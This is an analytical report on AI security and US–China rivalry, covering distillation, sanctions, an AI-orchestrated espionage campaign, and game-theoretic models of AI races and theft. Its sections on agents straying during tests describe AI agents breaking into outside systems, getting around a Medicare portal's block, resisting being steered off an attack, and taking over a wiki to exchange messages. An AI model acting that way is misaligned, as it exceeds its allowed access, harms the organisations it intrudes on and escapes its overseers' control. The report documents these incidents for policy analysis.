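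It is hard to believe that copying alone explains how Chinese AI companies are narrowing the gap. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work. DeepSeek became famous for getting more out of fewer chips. Methods also spread through published research and downloadable models, which companies can learn from without breaking anyone's terms of use. China's Commerce Ministry attributes the progress to long-term investment in basic research and open cooperation. The ministry has an obvious interest in that explanation, but skilled researchers with access to published work would narrow the gap even without copying other models' answers.

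By the end of 2027, about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power will come from American chips, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, smuggle others and rent many more in foreign data centres. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. They carried their training data in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives, and planned to fly home with the finished model. Smuggled and rented chips are hard to count, so China may have more computing power than the estimates assume. If it does, computing power alone should put it less than 13 months behind, which leaves less of its progress to be explained by copying.

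Public evidence cannot show how much progress is due to copying. The cleanest test would be to train the same Chinese model with and without the copied data and compare the results, which only the Chinese developers could do. American companies can see the questions sent to their models, but not how the answers are used. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, but that count does not show how many were used for training. MiniMax, for instance, also used Claude Code for ordinary internal programming, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, which may have sped up its work without copying any of the model's abilities.

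The amount of copied data is not a reliable guide to its value either. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion copied tokens would be a tiny part of the total, but they may matter a great deal if they teach a model to reason through hard problems or use software tools. Their value also depends on the company, since a strong team with a good model can gain more from the same answers than a weak team can. There may therefore be no fixed way to divide the credit between copying and talent.

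The measured lag is an imperfect measure of the American lead. It is based on test scores, and a model trained by distillation may do better on the kinds of problem it copied than on unfamiliar work. It also leaves out unreleased models, so the American lead might be longer than it looks. Finally, it shows how far behind China is while Chinese developers can still query the best American models. If distillation saves Chinese developers several months, China could fall further behind once American developers found a way to stop it or stopped selling their best models.

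### Accusations and sanctions

Copying has damaged relations between the American and Chinese governments. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he said the government had evidence of improper copying, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Beijing warned that it would answer any penalties with its own. It repeated the warning after the September advisory, though the Commerce Ministry also said it was willing to hold talks with Washington on AI.

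The State Department responded to the Ding case on 19 October 2026 by sanctioning Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. China's Commerce Ministry called the move egregious and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said it had received no warning, The Straits Times reported in *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. However, the indictment describes an agreement in which Ding gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 percent of Zhisuan in exchange for investment.

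The sanctions came two months after Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. The State Department did not need to show such intent, because the law it used covers the theft of American trade secrets, whoever benefits. But the matter soon became a dispute between the two governments. A similar shift is under way with distillation. In ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, an analyst named Qian observes that beliefs about how China's AI industry rose, "whether fully substantiated or not", increasingly lead Americans to treat technological competition as a national security issue.

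Neither government is known to have responded to these losses with sabotage or force. This is mildly reassuring, since it shows that large-scale copying can go on for nearly two years without leading to an attack. But the models that Chinese companies allegedly copied were mostly commercial products, and neither government's survival depended on them, whereas it might seem to depend on an AGI.

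## AI systems that attack or stray into outside networks

Even if no one steals or copies a developer's AI, it can cause trouble between states if it enters a foreign network and a government mistakes an accident or a crime for another state's operation. In 2025, hackers whom Anthropic links to the Chinese state conducted espionage with an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. In 2026, several American developers admitted that their agents had broken into outside systems during tests, including one belonging to the Australian government.

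### The espionage campaign of 2025

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), hackers used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations around the world and broke into a small number of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and over the next ten days worked out its extent, closed accounts and warned the affected organisations. It published its findings two months later and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it named GTG-1002.

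Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons for this attribution in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he could not reveal all the evidence.

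Outsiders cannot verify the attribution. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same group attacked them. American agencies had recently published such traces for another Chinese campaign. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms and research labs.

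Most of the critics questioned how much the AI had done more than they questioned China's responsibility. Anthropic said that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that he was being manipulated by people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they regulate, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Klein himself said that people had done the hardest part, building the system that directed Claude, and that a person reviewed Claude's results between stages. These criticisms weaken the claim that AI can run an espionage campaign almost alone, but they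 have little bearing on who ordered this one.

Even a correct attribution would not reveal what the hackers wanted. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group with access to private models had little reason to use an American one, whose owner would probably notice. She suspected that the hackers wanted publicity, to show Washington what they could do. A simpler explanation is that Claude was the best tool available and the hackers accepted the risk of losing their accounts. Each explanation would call for a different response from Washington, but the public evidence is not enough to tell which is right.

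### Agents that strayed during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models also got into the systems of a Modal Labs customer and a user's account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists similar admissions that followed. Anthropic found that its models had hacked three organisations, and Meta found that one of its models had hacked another company. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked.

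### The Medicare case

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system during an internal evaluation that asked it to research medical spending, not to hack. OpenAI had not given the agent all the safeguards of a public model. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent got around the block. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

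The agent read public and unpublished material, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept its access.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, while reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

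The notice was emailed to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia first looked at it the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated the incident "low" in impact. They also told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September. By then officials were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

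Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, after expressing Australia's "extreme concern" to Altman. The government set up a taskforce to review how it handled such incidents and to consider whether anyone had committed a crime. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent's contact with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal". One of the three was the Institute of Health and Welfare, where the agent had tried to get unpublished data. Two weeks after the email, the government's public account was still incomplete.

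OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had since learned to warn people even with partial information. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

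On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review but did not publish the review. It promised an AI safety regulator and legislation in 2027. Albanese said that companies would have to report incidents, but the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government will also consider making it an offence for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. The federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation under existing law because nobody had formally reported a crime.

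Australia treated the intrusion throughout as a company's failure. Albanese complained to Altman, and the dispute ended in proposals for domestic law. Australia took this approach although it already had other quarrels with American technology firms. Washington had criticised its ban on social media for children under 16, and Australia had refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law.

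### How a government could misread an incident

A similar intrusion might turn out worse between rival states, because it can take a long time to find out whose agent was responsible, and in a military crisis a government might have to decide how to respond within hours. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but about a week passed before OpenAI said whose agent it was. In late September 2026 Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI systems, reported crude attempts in May and June to hack Library and Archives Canada. The attempts resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently link them to the company. It also found unauthorised activity on US government sites, some of it "not clearly attributable to OpenAI", according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*.

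An accident can also look much like an attack. An agent that strays may exploit the same flaws and use the same stolen passwords as a spy, and it may be just as persistent. Albanese said the Medicare agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". When Mythos 5 attacked a real target during a British government test, Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model it was dealing with real people.

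The victim's records show what the agent did, but the developer holds the record of what it was asked to do. Australia knew that the agent had been researching medical spending because OpenAI said so. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's network, Beijing would have had to rely on an American company's account, and OpenAI's past conduct might not help persuade it. On 27 June, weeks before the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, its staff received an alert about suspicious activity and decided that the test did not need to stop. A hostile government could interpret that decision as permission for the agent to continue.

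Identifying the model does not show who was using it either. In the GTG-1002 case, a victim who traced the attack only as far as Claude might have suspected an American operation, although the hackers were probably Chinese. Some of Anthropic's evidence against China came from the hackers' work habits, such as the office hours and the holiday they kept. An agent that needs less human direction would leave fewer such clues.

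A state could also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Kwon told the Australian hearing that agents could do by accident what others might do intentionally. Each real accident makes that excuse more believable. But the state would need a developer to take the blame, and the developer might have to produce false records and keep its staff quiet.

Prior suspicion matters a great deal when the evidence is ambiguous. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an intrusion was an attack are

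odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | accident).

Suppose the evidence is twice as likely after an accident as after an attack, so the last fraction is 1/2. An ally that initially put the chance of an attack at 1 percent would lower it to about 0.5 percent. A rival that started at 80 percent, or odds of four to one, would drop to two to one, or 67 percent. Both governments would have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the rival would still think it had probably been attacked.

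### How dangerous a misreading would be

The Australian case is weak evidence against this argument. Australia is an ally of the United States, and it learned of the intrusion and its explanation in the same email, so it never had to guess who was inside its network. Hugging Face did have to guess, but it is a company and has no armed forces. Canada and the United States still lack a full explanation for some of the activity on their government sites. Neither treated it as an attack by a foreign state, but the known attempts failed or did little harm.

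No AI agent is publicly known to have strayed from a developer's test into the government network of a rival nuclear power. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the public knows the names of only a few of the organisations that OpenAI warned, and a Chinese or Russian ministry that found an American agent in its systems might keep quiet about it.

OpenAI's agents took over a programmers' wiki in Germany and used it to exchange messages. China's Ministry of State Security treated this as a failure of AI safety and complained that the companies involved had been slow to disclose it, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*. The ministry also warned that such groups of agents are hard to detect and trace. It might have reacted less calmly if the agents had turned up in its own systems instead of on a German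 website.

Even a government that wrongly blames a rival for an intrusion would usually conclude that the rival was spying. States spy on one another constantly and seldom respond to it with force. When Anthropic accused a Chinese state group of attacking about thirty organisations, including some government agencies, the public argument was mostly about how much of the work Claude had done. The excuse that an intrusion was an accident may also help to keep the peace, since a government that does not want a confrontation can accept it without looking weak.

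Misreading an incident is most dangerous when spying looks like preparation for an attack. An intruder in a network that controls nuclear weapons might be spying or preparing to disable them, and the defender may not be able to tell which. An AI agent that entered a rival's AGI project could also look like the start of deliberate sabotage, especially if the rival already feared falling behind. The available cases do not show whether states would misread an incident this way, because they involved companies, public websites and a statistics portal.

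Prompt notice from the developer would remove some of the doubt, but developers mostly decide whether to give it. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A duty to tell Australia would not require developers to tell a Chinese ministry, which is one reason Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. A warning sent within hours would also be based on incomplete facts, and a suspicious government might treat any later correction as a sign that the first account was a lie.

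## Does the risk of theft speed up a race or slow it down?

The risk of theft can affect a government's decisions before any theft happens. If leaders think a rival will copy whatever their country builds, they will expect to gain less from building it first and to have less time to test it. The rival's leaders have less to fear from coming second if they think they can steal AGI soon afterwards.

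Weak security may therefore leave the leader less time for safety work, which makes a race more dangerous. It may also lower the stakes of the race and give the follower an alternative to attacking, both of which make a race less dangerous. Better security would reverse all three effects.

### Less time for safety

Aschenbrenner's argument for protecting AGI, in *Situational Awareness*, has five steps.

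1. An American developer builds a model that can do AI research without human help.
2. China steals the weights and puts copies of the model to work on its own research, even if it was far behind until then.
3. The American lead shrinks from one or two years to one or two months.
4. Neither country feels able to stop and test its systems, because being even a few months ahead in superintelligence could bring a decisive military advantage.
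5. Both go on to superintelligence with hardly any precautions.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, likewise warns that theft could erase years of advantage and make racing worse.

The fourth step assumes that a leader whose lead is secure from theft would use it for safety work. A leader two years ahead could instead use that time to get further ahead. The lead that matters to a company is the one over its nearest competitor, which may be another American company a few weeks behind. Preventing Chinese theft does not lengthen that lead. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore stronger for a single national project, or for a government that can make all its developers slow down together, than for today's competing companies.

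A narrower lead could also make the follower more careful. A state that is far behind may think that cutting corners is its only chance of winning, and the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support for this. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of what atomic spying might teach AI developers, accepts that theft could reduce risk in this way. It still concludes that spying probably increases risk overall, because it makes rivals more hostile as well as narrowing the gap between them.

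Security measures can also slow research. Aschenbrenner argues that a 10 percent slowdown would be worthwhile for the country, even though a company that accepted it alone would fall behind its competitors. At 90 percent of normal speed, a year's research takes about 13.3 months, a delay of 1.3 months. If theft would erase a six-month lead, the measures save time on average only if they reduce the chance of theft by more than 22 percentage points. For a two-year lead, a reduction of about six points would be enough. Measures that a state can easily get around might therefore lose more time than they save, especially when the lead is short.

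Developers cannot put off decisions about security until AGI is close, because secure data centres take years to build. Aschenbrenner warns that an unprepared developer would have to choose between continuing with a model that China could steal and losing its lead while it waited for better security. Tightening security too late could be worse than either, because China might already have stolen a model that speeds up research. The United States would then be racing a rival with much the same tools, even if it prevented further thefts.

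### Lower stakes

The argument that theft discourages racing starts from what a government would gain by winning.

1. If the loser can steal AGI soon after the winner builds it, the winner will not be its only owner for long.
2. Winning is then worth less, and losing is less harmful.
3. States give up safety for speed because winning is so much better than losing, so a smaller difference gives them less reason to race.
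4. Better security makes the difference larger again.

The forum post *Hot Take* describes two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would make a profit or gain a military advantage by training one, and only a philanthropist would pay for AGI. If nobody could steal a model, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the others, so each would have a huge incentive to be first. The real world lies in between. According to the post, each improvement in security reduces the number of possible thieves and so makes racing more attractive.

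Economic research supports the third step. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

Repeated theft could also keep the leader from opening the wide gap that a decisive advantage may require. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first score racing against a rival that holds back at 4 and mutual restraint at 3. They then lower the 4 to 3 for several reasons, including this one. A state that trusts its rival to hold back would then gain nothing by racing, though it would still gain if the score fell only to 3.5. They say that only the order of the scores matters, but whether theft and the other obstacles are serious enough to change that order is a matter of judgement.

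A single theft may not stop the leading state from extending its lead. The thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft, and if AI research has become very fast, that copy may be out of date within weeks. To keep up, the thief would have to break in again or improve the model as quickly as its owner does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that very fast progress would also make it harder for the leader to control its own AI, and that a state that loses control of its AI has no decisive advantage either. This may be a good reason not to race, but it would apply even if theft were impossible.

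A more serious difficulty is that security may change during the race. A government deciding whether to race cares about how well it could protect AGI once it had it, and today's security may be a poor guide to that. Aschenbrenner expects Washington to demand strict security eventually, perhaps only when superintelligence is near. If American leaders expect the same, weak security today does not make winning seem much less valuable to them. But rivals can still steal the research that leads to AGI, so the United States could lose its lead and still have as much reason to race.

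Better security at one developer also affects its rival's plans. A state that expects to steal the winner's work can save money by letting others do the research. Once it can no longer count on theft, it must develop AGI itself or accept a permanent disadvantage. So even if American leaders did not want to race, protecting American models could lead China to spend more on developing its own.

### Less reason to attack

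Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence. They accept two assumptions that supporters of such a project make. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. The two possibilities are then:

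- **Espionage works.** China steals the project's research or its models and keeps pace, so the United States has helped to pay for its rival's programme.
- **Espionage fails.** China expects to be at the mercy of the United States and may use force to stop the project before it is finished.

According to Katzke and Futerman, China might believe that it could attack data centres and chip factories with cyber operations or conventional weapons and still keep the conflict limited, short of all-out nuclear war. Strict security could even make such an attack easier, because a government that wants to guard a project closely is likely to concentrate it in a few places. Such security could also drive away researchers who do not want to work under constant surveillance.

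Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but China could watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also advises assuming that China is good at spying and will follow American AI closely. Finally, China might think it had a good enough chance of winning the race itself. For that, the two countries would have to be nearly level in the race, and neither would have time to spare for safety.

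Theft could bring about this last situation. A follower that can steal the leader's work can still hope to catch up, so it has less reason to fight. But theft gives the follower that hope by narrowing the leader's lead, and Aschenbrenner wants to prevent a narrow lead because it leaves so little time for safety.

The value of this peace depends on how likely an attack would otherwise be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that an attack is likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a project. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could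 see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Racing could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages for themselves or deny them to rivals. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), RAND's work on the subject finds that the risk depends on four things: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by carrying it out, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The prospect of theft mainly affects the first, since a follower that expects to copy AGI expects a smaller shift. Slow adoption of AI by the economy and the armed forces also reduces the expected shift, because it gives a follower time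 to catch up without stealing anything. Better security is therefore less likely to provoke an attack if AI spreads slowly.

The leader might also attack to keep the advantages of AGI for itself, and a successful theft could tempt it to do so. If the United States learned that China had copied its AGI, it might have only a short time to disable Chinese data centres before China could make much use of the copy. The chance to steal may therefore make the follower less likely to attack but the leader more likely to.

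A state can both steal and attack, since spies inside a developer's network could copy a model and later damage the original. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if better security keeps spies out, missile strikes may be the only credible threat left to the state that is behind in the race.

### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how the three effects can conflict. Two states are racing to build AGI, and one will win. Having AGI alone is worth 100 to a state, sharing it is worth 50 to each, and not having it is worth 0. The loser steals the winner's AGI with probability q. The winner starts with a six-month lead, which a successful theft erases.

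The winner can expect 100(1 − q) + 50q, or 100 − 50q. The loser can expect 50q. The gain from winning rather than losing is the difference between the two:

(100 − 50q) − 50q = 100(1 − q).

The expected lead is 6(1 − q) months. Suppose also that attacking the winner's project is worth 10 to the follower after costs. The follower expects 50q from waiting and trying to steal, so it attacks if 50q is below 10.

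| | Good security (q = 0.1) | Poor security (q = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's expected value | 95 | 60 |
| Loser's expected value | 5 | 40 |
| Gain from winning rather than losing | 90 | 20 |
| Expected lead | 5.4 months | 1.2 months |
| Does the follower attack? | Yes | No |

With poor security, the winner has almost no time for safety work. Good security gives the winner more than four times as long, but it also gives both states a much stronger reason to race and leads the follower to attack, which doesn't happen when security is poor.

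Good security could make states hurry while they are still trying to build AGI, because it increases the gain from winning. Once one of them has built it, good security could allow the winner to slow down, because it protects the winner's lead. Which effect matters more depends on when the most dangerous mistakes are likely to happen. If the main danger comes from systems at or beyond the level of AGI, a few extra months after AGI is built could be worth a faster race to build it.

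A developer can sometimes improve its security without provoking an attack. In this example the follower attacks only when q is below 0.2. If the developer reduces q from 0.8 to 0.3, its expected lead grows from 1.2 to 4.2 months, but the follower still expects 15 from waiting, so it does not attack. However, the gain from winning rises from 20 to 70. A real government would not know its rival's threshold, but the example suggests that the first improvements to weak security may carry less risk of war than the last ones.

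The threshold also depends on how much each state values having AGI when its rival has it too. Suppose shared possession is worth only 30 to each, because both fear an accident or a war. The gain from winning is still 100(1 − q), since the lower value reduces the winner's and loser's payoffs after a theft by the same amount. But the follower now attacks if 30q is below 10, or q is below one third. If shared possession is worth less than 10, the follower attacks even if it is sure it could steal the model, so the prospect of theft prevents an attack only if the follower believes that sharing AGI with its rival would be reasonably safe.

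### Chips and skill

The example assumes that a thief catches up at once. In practice, the thief would need enough chips to run many copies of the model and to train the next one. Suppose the leader needs four months to train a better model, and the thief has a fifth as much computing power. If both use their chips equally well, the thief needs 20 months for the same work. They have equally good models just after the theft, but then the leader pulls ahead again.

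This limit is important because the United States currently has far more AI computing power than China, but that lead may not last. Aschenbrenner thinks China might eventually build larger data centres than the United States can, in which case a stolen model could be enough for China to win. China could also concentrate its chips on one project while American companies divided theirs among several, so the national totals may overstate the American advantage.

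The thief also needs people who can run and improve the model. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 that stealing GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, would not help China much without the methods used to train it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that researchers rely on knowledge they cannot easily write down, such as a sense of which ideas are worth trying. This kind of judgement is much harder for a spy to copy than a file or a description of a method. A rival could hire experienced researchers instead, but might not trust them.

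Chinese developers already have many skilled researchers, so a lack of skill would hold back a smaller state or a criminal group much more than it would China. A stolen AGI might also supply some of the missing expertise. Once the thieves had it running, they could ask it how to adapt it to different chips or what to try next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI to change how much expertise a thief needs, so the limits on copying today's models may be weaker for AGI.

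In the example, if a theft erased only half the lead, the winner would keep an expected lead of 6(1 − q/2) months. At q = 0.8 that is 3.6 months instead of 1.2. But the follower would also gain less from stealing, so it would have more reason to attack. Export controls on chips could have both effects, since they make a stolen model less useful.

### Careless and undetected thieves

A thief may take less care with a model than its developer did. It may not have the developer's test results or know about faults the developer found. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to release their models safely. If a thief lost control of a stolen AGI, the harm might spread beyond the thief's borders. Sharing AGI through theft could therefore be worth much less to both states than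 sharing it by agreement.

The leader may not know that a theft has happened. In the example, an expected lead of 5.4 months means a 90 percent chance of six months and a 10 percent chance of none. A leader that discovers the theft can change its plans, but one that doesn't may spend six months testing its model while a rival is already using a copy to build something better. If the leader instead assumes that its model has been stolen, it may rush when no theft has happened.

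Governments could also disagree widely about how likely theft is. The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Earlier that year, War on the Rocks (2025) described a report in which the company Gladstone AI said Chinese intelligence probably already had access to American developers' weights. A leader that believed the first report and a follower that believed the second would make their decisions with very different values of q.

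Such a disagreement could combine the worst features of good and poor security. Weak security shortens the lead whether or not governments know about it, but it can reduce the motives for racing and attacking only if they know. Suppose the leader believes that q is 0.1 when it is really 0.8. It races for what it thinks is a gain of 90, but its expected lead is only 1.2 months. If the follower also underestimates its own ability to steal, it may attack as well.

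### Criminals and investors

Criminals or terrorists, as well as rival states, could steal a model and use it for hacking or to help develop weapons. Aschenbrenner fears that new weapons of mass destruction would spread to dozens of states. The post *Hot Take* accepts that the case for better security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about misuse. It also suggests that companies might decide not to create dangerous abilities if they knew criminals would get them, though this relies on companies caring more about that danger than about their profits.

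Reaching SL3 on RAND's security scale should keep out most criminals but not a leading intelligence agency, so it would reduce misuse but have little effect on what China could expect to steal. The possible benefits of theft between states therefore don't justify leaving models exposed to everyone else.

The claim that theft discourages racing is hardest to reconcile with the behavior of investors. If a stolen AGI were worth so little to its developer, investors should hesitate to fund one that states could copy. Yet *Hot Take* itself admits that OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single funding round with the explicit aim of building AGI. The post calls this confusing, and finds it equally mysterious that companies pay to develop models and then give them away.

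Investors may underestimate the risk of theft, or expect security to improve in time. They may also have less to lose from theft than a government would. A company earns money by selling access to its models, and it could keep most of its customers even if a foreign intelligence agency were secretly running a copy. The same theft would defeat the aim of a government that wanted to be the only one with AGI. The risk of theft might therefore deter governments from starting national projects but do little to slow private companies, which currently do most AGI development.

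## What mathematical models and experiments say about AI races

Economists and game theorists have turned some of these arguments into mathematical models with explicit assumptions, so anyone can check what follows from them. None of the four models below includes theft, so any lessons about security must be inferred from what they do include, such as how much a winner gains and what rivals know about each other.

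### A race decided in one move

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

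In one model of an AI race, each of n teams values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability affects who wins much more than cutting corners on safety does. The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others do. The result depends on what the teams know.

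- **Nobody knows any capability, including their own.** Every team chooses s = µ/(en), or 1 if that is higher than 1. This ignorance is less strange than it sounds, because a developer may know its resources well and still not know how hard AI is to build.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** It chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. A weak team takes more risks because it is unlikely to win otherwise, and its carelessness does no harm if it loses.
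- **Everyone knows everything.** The strongest team wins with s = ∆/e, up to 1, where ∆ is its lead in capability over the runner-up.

The last formula comes from the runner-up's choice between overtaking the leader and letting it win. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must set its own safety level just below s − ∆, for an expected payoff of about s − ∆. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = ∆/e, which is the highest safety level a leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. A leader can therefore be completely safe if it is far ahead, but has to cut its precautions if a rival is close.

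For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. Once they have information, the teams with most to gain from cutting corners learn that they are in that position. When skill matters a lot, the race is more dangerous if teams know each other's skill than if each knows only its own, because two teams are more likely to be close in skill than to be both weak. But when skill matters less and enmity is low, it is safer for teams to know each other's skill. A modest lead is then enough for the leader to be completely safe, provided it knows how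 far ahead it is.

More teams make the race more dangerous in most cases. With five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 and no information, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent.

Theft could change both terms in ∆/e. Only the relative size of the payoffs matters in this model, so e is 1 minus the ratio of the value of losing to the value of winning. The prospect of stealing a finished AI raises the value of losing and lowers the value of winning, which reduces e. Stealing research before anyone has won reduces the lead, ∆. Suppose the leader starts with ∆ = 0.6 and e = 1, and so chooses a safety level of 0.6. The safety level stays the same if theft halves both numbers, but falls to 0.4 if theft halves ∆ and reduces e only to 0.75.

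If this inference is right, protecting algorithmic secrets during the race helps the leader to be careful, but protecting the finished weights gives both sides more reason to hurry. The claim about weights depends on states placing some value on sharing AGI with a rival. If they place none on it, e stays at 1 however easy theft is.

Spying can also raise the risk in one way while lowering it in another. With µ = 2 and e = 1, and each side knowing only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33 percent. It would rise to 42 percent if both sides' spies only observed, but fall to 23 percent if they could also steal the finished AI and this halved e.

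### When a mutual pause can hold

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster can be no worse than losing to a rival at the highest level of enmity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, drops this restriction. It considers two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

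A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and losing control costs both states C. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (winning brings no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes all). C can be greater than 1. A state whose rival has paused will also pause if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1,

where P is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, and σ measures technological uncertainty. When σ is small, the more capable state is almost sure to win. When it is large, neither can be confident.

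Suppose the states are equally capable (P = ½) and σ is 0.1. If the winner takes all, each state will join a pause when losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If W is 0.7, this threshold falls to 0.8. A state that is far behind is harder to persuade to pause, because it would almost certainly lose if both sides were careful. When P is close to 1 and the winner takes all, its threshold is 4.2.

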